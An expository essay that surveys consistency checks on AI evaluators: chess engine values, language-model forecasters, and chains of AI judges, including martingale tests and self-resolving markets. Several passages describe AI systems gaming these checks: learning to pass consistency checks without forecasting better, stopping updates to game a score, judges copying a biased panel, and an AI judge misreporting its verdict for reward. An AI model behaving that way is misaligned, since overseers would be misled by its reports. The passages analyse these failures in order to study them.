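The Bellman tests miss a bias towards White, but the mirror test shows it at twice its size. The reverse is true of a bias towards the player to move. A different kind of check can therefore expose errors that more checks of the same kind never would. An engine that overvalues knights still passes all four tests, because the error follows the knights from one position to the next.

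Hu and colleagues' results include what looks like a real case. Among the pairs that Kimi K2 Turbo scored normally, its evaluations of a position and its left-right reflection differed by 0.95 pawns on average, the smallest difference of the six models. On the unreflected positions, its evaluations differed from Stockfish's by 3.96 pawns on average. Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead and makes errors of its own, but the language model's errors probably account for most of that gap.

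Endgames with few pieces can reveal such errors in Leela, because computers have worked out perfect play for these endgames. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with these solutions and counted a mistake whenever a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In the 4.7 million positions with a king and pawn on each side, a strong network made 20,884 mistakes on its own and 423 with 400 search simulations per move.

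In one endgame position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network rated the position after the drawing move at 0.91 for the player who had just moved, although the correct value is 0. It rated neither winning move above 0.85. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. A recommended-move check at 400 nodes would probably have detected little inconsistency, because the evaluations before and after the move would both have been far too high.

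## Forecasters checked before the events are known

Forecasts, unlike evaluations of middle-game chess positions, can eventually be checked against the truth. By the start of 2028, for example, we will know whether Switzerland has held a referendum on joining the European Union. Until then, a developer has two imperfect ways to assess how well a language model forecasts such events. The developer can ask the model about past events, which works only if its training data did not contain the outcomes, or check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other.

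In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues took the second route, using the kind of rule that Fluri and colleagues had applied to chess. Some of their questions had outcomes that were already known but came after the models' training data, so they could test directly whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate.

### Ten checks, one of them close to the Bellman equation

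Let F(P) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an event P. The forecaster answers every question separately, without seeing the related ones.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P in other words) |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
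| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(Q) × F(P given Q) + (1 − F(Q)) × F(P given not Q) |

All ten follow from the rules of probability, so true probabilities satisfy them just as true values satisfy the Bellman equation.

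The simplest consistency check is negation, which requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 1. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to a candidate winning and 0.6 to the same candidate not winning, the total is 1.1, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 0.05 or more.

Cond checks conditional probability. A forecaster that gives a party a 0.5 chance of winning an election, and a 0.6 chance of cutting taxes if it wins, must give 0.3 to the party both winning and cutting taxes. Recognising that two questions mean the same thing is enough to pass the paraphrase check, but it doesn't help with Cond.

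ExpEvidence, short for expected evidence, splits a forecast according to whether some other event happens. Let P be a recession next year and Q a rise in interest rates. Suppose that the forecaster gives Q a probability of 0.4, and gives P a probability of 0.7 if rates rise and 0.3 if they don't. Its plain forecast for a recession must then be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

This has the form of a Bellman equation with no intermediate reward and no discount, as in chess. The present estimate equals the weighted average of the estimates for two possible next situations. But in reinforcement learning the environment determines how often each next state follows, and the learner can observe those frequencies, whereas here the forecaster supplies the weight of 0.4 itself. It also gives both conditional forecasts now, before anyone knows what happens to interest rates, so the check doesn't compare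 today's belief with one formed later.

If one kept adding conditions until they settled whether there was a recession, the forecast would have to be 0 or 1, which would correspond to reaching the end of a game. ExpEvidence splits only once and never reaches a known outcome, so it can miss an error shared by all the forecasts. If the forecaster overrates the chance of a recession by 0.1 whatever happens to interest rates, its forecasts become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.56, which still pass the check because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. The negation check also misses this error if the forecaster underrates the chance of no recession by 0.1. It does catch a general tendency to say yes. If that tendency raises both forecasts by 0.1, they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

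### Putting a price on an inconsistency

A gap of 0.1 may not be equally bad in two different checks. To compare checks on a common scale, Paleka and colleagues use the arbitrage metric, which is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts if they were prices in a betting market.

In their market, a trader can move the price of an event from F to a new price p. If the event happens, the trader receives log p − log F, and if it doesn't, log(1 − p) − log(1 − F). The trader therefore earns money by moving the price towards the outcome and loses money by moving it away. The market maker's losses are limited because the price changes with the trade, whereas a bookmaker who kept offering the same inconsistent odds could lose any amount.

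With forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not P, the trader's best strategy is to move the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1.

| Trade | Profit if P happens | Profit if P does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Move P from 0.5 to 0.45 | −0.1065 | 0.0962 |
| Move not P from 0.6 to 0.55 | 0.1166 | −0.0861 |
| Total | about 0.010 | about 0.010 |

The trader gains about 0.01 either way. For negation, a formula gives the same result directly:

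−2 log [ √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) ] = −2 log [ √(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6) ] ≈ 0.01

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is 0.01 or more, so this pair is at the threshold. The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only 0.0001. The same gap gives a larger profit when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the first pair's total, but the profit is about 0.057.

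The trader's profit equals the improvement in the forecasts' logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. A guaranteed profit of 0.01 therefore means that the corrected pair would have scored 0.01 better than the original pair whatever happened. Like the smallest possible mistake in a pair of chess evaluations, the guaranteed profit is a lower limit on the error, so forecasts with a guaranteed profit of zero could still be wrong by any amount.

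### Whether consistent forecasters were more accurate

The experiment used eight language models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning, but the two o1 models answered only with it.

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related groups, and a further model call rejected groups that didn't have the intended logical structure. Each forecaster answered 500 groups per check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost.

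The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The researchers left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for answering 0.5 to every question.

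In the table below, a positive correlation means that forecasters with smaller arbitrage violations tended to have better Brier scores. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the check.

| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
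| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On this metric, Cond predicted accuracy very well on both sets, while ExpEvidence, the nearest relative of the Bellman equation, barely predicted it. The researchers also tried a second metric, which measures how far the forecasts stray from what random noise alone would produce. With that metric, the correlations on the two sets were 0.77 and 0.06 for ExpEvidence, and 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks together. So the result for a single check can depend heavily on how one measures a violation.

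Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and don't claim that the pattern will hold for later ones. They also note that more capable models may be better at both forecasting and consistency. They correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. Those correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. General ability could therefore account for much of the aggregate result, though it explains the 0.92 for Cond less convincingly.

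The sample is also very small. The eight models gave at most 15 forecasters (counting two versions of GPT-4o), and several shared an underlying model. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The aggregate correlation for news questions is just below that.

### A forecaster that always answers 50%

Paleka and colleagues remark that a bad forecaster could pass the paraphrase, negation and ExpEvidence checks by answering 50% to every question. Working through the other checks shows that this forecaster passes seven of the ten in all. It fails Cond, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which gives an arbitrage profit of about 0.07.

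On the news questions, the three checks that it fails have the highest correlations. This may be a coincidence, but a plausible reason is that the other seven partly reward caution, since a weak forecaster that hedges towards 50% will look consistent on them. A check that hedging cannot satisfy is a better test of whether the forecaster has worked out how the events are related.

Adding more consistency checks can't catch every inaccurate forecaster. A forecaster can give a probability of 1 to every event in one detailed but mistaken account of the future, and 0 to every other event. It will still pass all ten checks, and any other check that follows from the rules of probability.

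### Correcting forecasts by trading against them

The trader's calculation produces a consistent set of forecasts as well as a profit. Paleka and colleagues used this calculation to build ArbitrageForecaster, which wraps around an ordinary forecaster and works as follows.

1. It takes a question and generates one or more related questions, such as its negation.
2. It asks the ordinary forecaster for a probability on each.
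3. It finds the consistent probabilities that would earn the trader the guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the corrected probability for the original question.

For the pair 0.5 and 0.6 above, it would return 0.45.

One round of ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check it uses. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two into about 0.55 for the original question, and the second and third into about 0.65 for the first rewording. These two answers should be equal, but they still differ by about 0.1, as they did before.

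The remedy is to apply the procedure repeatedly to its own output. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, and the procedure generates the same related questions every time, the limit satisfies the check. This limit is a fixed point, but it need not be accurate. For paraphrases, each round averages the forecasts for neighbouring rewordings on the log-odds scale, log[p/(1 − p)], so the limit depends entirely on the original forecasts. The closed pair of states X and Y had the same problem.

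The researchers tried this with GPT-4o mini on a few of the ten checks. Using all ten would have taken 49 model calls per question for one round, and four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question. The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds. Each arrow shows how the average violation changed on the check that ArbitrageForecaster used.

| Check used | Violation on that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
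|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it used, though the gains did not reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by a factor of nine, but it also raised Cond violations from 0.062 to 0.131 and made the Brier score worse.

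The ExpEvidence version did better on the average of the ten checks and was slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence of an improvement. The gain might come from consulting several answers instead of one, and they suggest comparing the method with a forecaster that considers the related questions before it answers.

A correction with a guaranteed profit can still make forecasts less accurate, because the guarantee covers the two forecasts together. In the worked example, if P happens, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse, and the compensating gain is on the question about not P. The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions. If GPT-4o mini answers negated questions less accurately, ArbitrageForecaster would mix those worse answers into better ones. Minimising residuals could likewise pull an estimate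 towards a worse one.

### Forecasting models in 2025 and 2026

All eight of these models are now at least about two years old. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock. The researchers divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that combinations of those ranges can form, one question per session. They did this for 100 pairs of stock and date.

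Their measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake at fixed odds. This equals the smallest d such that changing each forecast by at most d could make the whole set consistent. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.05 on this scale and 0.01 on the earlier one, so the figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

Inconsistency varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91. This supports the earlier finding with newer models and a more thorough test, though only in one domain. General ability could again be a common cause of accuracy and consistency. Memorization could be another, because some of the models' training data may cover the sample period. A model that had memorized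 the outcomes would be both accurate and perfectly consistent. Memorization can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the sample period.

The stock test also shows how much consistency leaves undetermined. Any consistent set of answers comes from some probability distribution over the four ranges, and three probabilities specify that distribution because all four must sum to 1. The rules of probability therefore reduce the 14 forecasts to three free numbers, but choosing those numbers correctly requires information about the stock.

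Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. In separate sessions, adding a note from the user such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" could increase inconsistency about tenfold. Since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, random variation was not the main cause. A model given all the questions together may need only arithmetic to make its answers fit, so separate sessions are the more informative test.

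Accuracy has improved since 2024. Earlier language models did much worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on the ForecastBench question set. The system's developers ran this evaluation themselves, and they describe ForecastBench as relatively easy.

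In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for stated confidence that matched the outcome, but not for consistency. They then ran it on consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving by 2028.

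The average arbitrage violation fell about 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The paper's main text gives the drop as 44%, but its detailed results don't support that. Violations of And fell by 75% and of ExpEvidence by 18%, while violations of negation rose by 46%. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had averaged 0.029 on the 2028 questions in 2024, so the small model was slightly less consistent than that older system before training and slightly more consistent afterward.

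Training on outcomes modestly improved consistency, whereas ArbitrageForecaster improved consistency without reliably improving accuracy. This difference is unsurprising, because perfectly accurate probabilities must be consistent, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong by almost any amount.

### Training on consistency itself

Researchers have started to use consistency as a training signal, in narrower settings than forecasting world events. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model generate flips of imaginary biased coins and rewards it for reporting a bias that fits them. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to describe its own behaviour, but the training doesn't test whether a probability matches anything outside the model, because the flips come from the model itself.

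*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes consistency as an additional reward for forecasters. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests using the trader's guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. This penalty has the advantage of being zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers. If it is zero, no further consistency test of the same answers could find a fault. Andrews stresses that a model's beliefs can be coherent and still terrible, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

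Paleka and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model trained on consistency might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggested training it against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail. Although this adversary would soon catch a model that answered 50% to everything, because those answers violate Cond, it could never catch a model that was certain of a single, coherent and wrong account of the future.

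## A judge that predicts the verdict of a later judge

The checks on forecasters compared answers that a model gave at about the same time. Another check compares a judge's verdict with that of a later judge who has read more. Suppose a quick judge skims a proof and gives the probability that it is correct. A careful judge then reads it line by line, along with the quick judge's notes, and a panel decides. Because every judge estimates the same thing, whether the proof is correct, an equation connects their verdicts. This differs from a checker rating a judge's evaluation, where no arithmetic connects the two scores.

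### Each verdict is the average of the possible next ones

If 100 proofs look alike to the quick judge and 60 of them are correct, the best verdict it can give each one is 0.6. The careful judge detects differences among them and sorts them into two piles of 50, with 45 correct proofs in one and 15 in the other, so it gives 0.9 to each proof in the first pile and 0.3 to each in the second. Its verdicts also average 0.6, because sorting the proofs doesn't change how many are correct.

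In general, let Y be 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let I₁ be what the first judge knows and I₂ what the second knows, where I₂ includes everything in I₁. The verdicts are V₁ = E[Y | I₁] and V₂ = E[Y | I₂], the expected values of Y given what each judge knows. The law of iterated expectations is the general form of the sorting argument:

E[ E[Y | I₂] | I₁ ] = E[Y | I₁], and therefore V₁ = E[V₂ | I₁]

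This is the Bellman equation with no intermediate reward and no discount. The state is what the current judge knows. The process ends when someone establishes whether the proof is correct, and the verdict must then be 0 or 1. The requirement that the present belief equal the expected value of a later belief is called the martingale property.

A single revision from 0.6 to 0.9 does not violate the equation, which constrains only averages. To test the equation, a developer can collect many cases that the first judge rated 0.6 and average the second judge's verdicts on them. In this example those verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3, so 100 cases would reveal a systematic gap of about 0.06. The equation also holds across several links at once, so the developer can compare the quick judge directly with the panel.

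The martingale property also limits how much verdicts can change along the chain. A verdict of 0.6 has an expected squared distance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from the truth, and the squared revisions along the rest of the chain must add up to 0.24 on average. The careful judge's revision of 0.3 accounts for 0.09 of this, which leaves an average of 0.15 for the final decision. Judges whose verdicts regularly swing from 0.6 to 0.1 and back to 0.9 are therefore revising too much, regardless of which judge is right.

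Errors at the links add up, as they do with value functions, but here no discount shrinks them. If each judge in a chain of ten links overestimates the next verdict by 0.02 on average, the first verdict is 0.2 too high on average, even when the last is perfect.

### What the judges have to share

The derivation assumes that the later judge has all the information the earlier one had. Suppose half of all proofs are correct and two judges run separate tests, each of which gives the right answer 80% of the time. The first test is favourable, so the first judge gives the proof a 0.8 probability of being correct. If the second judge has both results, it gives 0.94 when its own test agrees (a 68% chance) and 0.5 when it doesn't, which averages 0.8. If it has only its own result, it gives 0.8 or 0.2, which averages 0.61, so the judges fail the check even though both calculated their probabilities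 correctly.

Silva and colleagues' meta-judge meets this condition in theory, because it receives the judge's inputs and evaluation. A checker that starts without the first judge's notes doesn't meet it, and neither does a weaker model that receives the notes but can't follow them.

The judges also need a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. Suppose the first judge has run no test and its prior is that half of all proofs are correct, while the second judge's prior is that one in five is. The first judge should give 0.5, and it should predict that the second will give 0.28 on average after running its 80% test. The gap reflects a disagreement about base rates, which a developer may well want to know about, but it doesn't show that either judge updated badly.

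Finally, the judge and its checker must apply the same standards, or there is no reason to expect their verdicts to agree on average. For example, the judge might estimate whether code works while the checker assesses whether it is readable.

This makes a consistency failure harder to interpret here than in chess. If a chess evaluation changes across a forced move, at least one of the two values is wrong, but two judges in a chain can disagree and both be right, given each one's information and assumptions.

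### A chain that passes every check and is 20 points too high

The table shows the chain with a biased panel. Each row covers one stage, for cases that the quick judge can't tell apart.

| | Cases the careful judge likes | Cases it doubts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Quick judge's verdict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careful judge's verdict | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Panel accepts | 90% | 30% | 60% |
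| Actually correct | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The quick judge predicts the careful judge's average verdict exactly, and the careful judge predicts how often the panel accepts in each group. Both judges therefore pass their consistency checks, even though every verdict is 20 points too high.

A chain of AI judges could easily learn to predict its final judge's mistakes. Suppose the final judge is a panel that is too generous to polished arguments. A developer trains a careful judge on the panel's decisions, then trains a quick judge on the careful judge's decisions. Both learn to forecast the panel, including its mistakes, just as a value function trained on an AI judge's scores learns to forecast those scores. Adding more judges in between wouldn't change that.

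The bias shows only when someone compares the panel's verdicts with the facts. If the facts can be obtained, this comparison needs fairly few cases. A random sample of 100 estimates the share of correct ones with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would stand out. But the people who establish the facts must not share the panel's bias toward polish.

### Trusting a later judgment

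Philosophers have argued over a version of this relation in which the two judges are one person at different times. van Fraassen (1995) gave it the name Reflection in an earlier paper, *Belief and the Will* (1984). It requires that

P(A, given that my later probability for A will be p) = p

so someone who supposes that tomorrow's opinion will be 0.9 should, on that supposition, hold 0.9 already. Averaging over the values that p might take gives the martingale property.

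*Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts the 1984 argument, which used a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. Suppose I give an event a probability of 0.6 today and know that I will give it 0.5 tomorrow. I should be willing to pay 60 cents today for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and to sell it back tomorrow for 50 cents, so I lose 10 cents whether or not the event happens.

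Critics found the principle's consequences hard to accept. According to van Fraassen, most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Knowing that he will soon be convinced the rocks are safe gives Ulysses no reason to believe it now. The bookmaker can still take his money, but the mistake is in his later belief, and adopting it early is a poor way to avoid the loss. In 1995, van Fraassen set out to generalise the principle and answer his critics, this time without relying on Dutch books.

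A chain of judges needs a version that covers other people's opinions. Spohn (2023) refers to this familiar generalisation as the expert principle. Roughly, we should adopt whatever probability we suppose an expert would give, but this applies only if the source really is an expert. A quick judge with information that the panel is too generous should give 0.4 and fail the consistency check. A developer who penalised that failure would train the judge to repeat the panel's error instead of correcting for it.

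### More computing time and no new evidence

In the cases so far, the later judge has had more evidence, but often it has the same evidence and more time to think. For example, a written proof already contains everything needed to decide whether it is correct. Standard probability theory then rules out a verdict of 0.6, because it requires a reasoner who accepts the axioms to immediately give every theorem a probability of 1.

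*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents a standard for reasoners who fall short of this. The reasoner gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities each day. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run in a reasonable time earns unbounded profits at these prices with limited risk.

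A longer treatment, *Logical Induction* (2016), derives many properties from that requirement. For instance, the requirement rules out prices for three mutually exclusive sentences that keep adding up to noticeably more than 1, since a trader could exploit them with the kind of arbitrage that Paleka and colleagues used on forecasters. Traders can also exploit prices that are coherent but wrong, because shares in a logical inductor's market pay out on proofs. If the reasoner kept pricing sentences at 0.6 when only 40% of them were true, and the proofs arrived soon enough, a trader could sell shares in all of them and gain about 20 cents per share on average.

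One theorem concerns what the reasoner expects of itself on the same day. If Eₙ is its expectation on day n and Xₙ is the nth in a sequence of quantities that a computer can list efficiently, then

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)") → 0

where the quotation marks indicate that the reasoner is estimating its own estimate. It learns, in other words, what it currently believes.

Another theorem compares today's expectations with those the reasoner will actually hold later:

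lim inf Eₙ(Xₙ) = lim inf sup Eₘ(Xₙ)

The limits are over n, and "sup" picks the highest expectation from day n onward. If the reasoner will at some later date expect at least 0.7 for every quantity in the sequence, then far enough along the sequence it already expects at least 0.7 on day n, up to an error that vanishes. A matching result covers falls. Without this, a trader could buy early and sell after the predictable rise, much as in the diachronic Dutch book. So a reasoner can approach something like the martingale property by thinking alone. In the shorter paper's summary, logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process".

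These results hold in the long run and guarantee very little about any particular day. *Logical Induction* points out that one could set every probability to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. The results guarantee nothing about a chain of five judges. The theorems also allow a reasoner's probabilities to become consistent long before it knows which sentences are true. In one example, exactly three of every seven sentences are true, and it is hard to tell which. The reasoner's probabilities for each group of seven soon add up to about 3, although it can't yet identify the true sentences.

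### Whether language models' beliefs drift predictably

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the martingale property on language models that reason in several steps. They fitted a straight line to the changes in belief:

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + noise

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. If beliefs have the martingale property, the earlier belief doesn't predict the change, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, with β₁ = 0.1 and β₀ = −0.05, a belief of 0.9 moves to 0.94 on average, and a belief of 0.1 moves to 0.06.

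The experiments tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the model acted as an area chair and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a submission. Each model reasoned either by chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) or by debating a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, a prompt to think critically about its opinion, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for what it already believed.

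The chain-of-thought score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain, and 48 of those scores were statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. report mean scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for value-laden questions and 0.086 for paper review. The paper-review figure appears to be an average of absolute values, and the signed average is about 0.057. The table gives signed averages of the published scores over the six models.

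| Chain of thought | No special prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The prompts had the expected effect in forecasting and little effect on value-laden questions. All three negative scores came from paper review under the prior-conforming prompt, which should produce positive scores.

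The scores are per step, so their effects could compound over a long chain of reasoning. A slope of 0.1 multiplies a belief's distance from the balance point by 1.1 at each step. If the balance point is 0.5 and the slope stays constant, a belief of 0.6 would rise to about 0.76 after ten steps without any new evidence, or to about 0.64 with the forecasting average slope of 0.037.

Debate's results differed between forecasting and paper review. None of its 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative. In paper review, all 18 were positive and averaged 0.14, higher than for chain of thought. He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all domains that debate reduces entrenchment, which seems too general given the paper-review results. DeepSeek R1 was clearly less prone to entrenchment than the other five models. It was also the only one trained by reinforcement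 learning to reason at length, so the averages may overstate entrenchment in newer models trained that way.

Forecasting setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. He et al. describe this link as causal, but they compared setups that differed in model and prompt, and controlling for those differences can't exclude every common cause. For paper review, they claim a similar link in the main text but say in the limitations section that they didn't show one. They suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as ground truth.

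A zero score is also easy to obtain. A model that never updates its beliefs scores exactly zero however inaccurate its initial beliefs are, as does a checker that repeats each judge's verdict. A model that adds 0.1 to every belief also has a slope of zero because the shift goes into β₀, even though its drift is perfectly predictable. He and colleagues propose trying the score as a training objective while also measuring accuracy. The accuracy measurement is essential because a developer who rewarded the score alone might get a model that had learned to stop updating.

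A positive score doesn't show which belief was wrong either. Suppose a model is too cautious at first, giving 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. If careful reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.8 and 0.2, the score is strongly positive and the final answers are right.

He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and fill in a probability after each step, rather than having the models report their own. The prompt asked GPT-4o for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The numbers therefore measure how one model's arguments affect another model that reads them. This is arguably closer to a chain of judges than to a single mind, and a reader too easily persuaded by one-sided argument could produce a positive score.

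The prompt also supplied the whole list of steps, so later steps could influence the beliefs the reader recorded for earlier ones. Imagine a reader who starts at 0.5 on every question and justifiably moves to 0.7 or 0.3. If hindsight shifts the recorded starting points to 0.52 and 0.48 respectively, they predict the direction of the change, and the score becomes positive even though the reasoning is sound. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other models and two people and found correlations from 0.72 to 0.88. This agreement suggests that different readers respond to the arguments in similar ways, but it doesn't rule out hindsight if they all saw the steps in the same format.

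### Paying forecasters by the last forecaster's report

He and colleagues looked for the martingale property in beliefs that models already had. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed payments that depend on it. Their market covers questions whose answers may never come, such as what effect a policy had. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, add some private information and report a probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The final report, r, then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from q′ to q receives

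r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

Suppose the forecast stood at 0.5 and the final report is 0.8. A forecaster who had reported 0.8 earns 0.193, compared with 0.167 for reporting 0.7 and 0.148 for 0.9. When the final report is fixed but uncertain, the best strategy is to report its expected value. If the later forecasters believe an honest report and use it properly, the martingale property makes that expected value equal to the forecaster's own belief. This gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly, though two incentives to misreport remain.

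The first problem arises because later forecasters read earlier reports. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the market starts at 0.5, the first forecaster has private information that justifies either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second forecaster knows almost nothing. Suppose the first forecaster believes 0.49. Reporting it earns a score of about −0.693 (before subtracting the score of the previous forecast), because the second forecaster will also report about 0.49 and agreement on an uncertain forecast scores poorly. Falsely reporting 0.99 leads the second forecaster to report about 0.99 and earns −0.055. An AI judge rewarded for agreeing with a checker that reads its verdict would have the same incentive to misreport.

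Hiding the report removes this temptation but gives the first judge another reason to misreport its belief. In the earlier example of two separate tests, the first judge believed 0.8 and expected a second judge who couldn't see the first test's result to give 0.61. If the first judge's payment depends on that second verdict, it should report 0.61, which is closer to the prior than its own belief.

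Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy is to put many independent forecasters between each report and the one that settles it. They prove that the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final report it can expect is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, where k is the number of later signals and δ measures how informative each one is. With tests that are right 80% of the time, 1 − δ is 0.8, and 21 later tests bring the bound below 0.01. With tests that are right 60% of the time, 1 − δ is about 0.98, and reaching the same bound takes 149 tests. Deterring lies takes fewer when each private signal has only two possible values, because any lie must then be large. Their condition for strict honesty then requires only six later signals in both cases.

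The last k forecasters have too few successors, so they receive a flat fee. Because nobody knows in advance when the market will close, even the last forecaster, whose report is decisive, has a reason to take care. With k = 6 and a closing probability of 1/26, which gives 26 forecasters on average, each forecaster has a 79% chance of a payment that depends on the report.

With enough successors, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by deviating if everyone else reports honestly and believes the others. The proof assumes rational, risk-neutral forecasters with a common prior, and private signals that are independent given the true answer. The market doesn't need a resolved outcome, but every forecaster must bring some information about the question.

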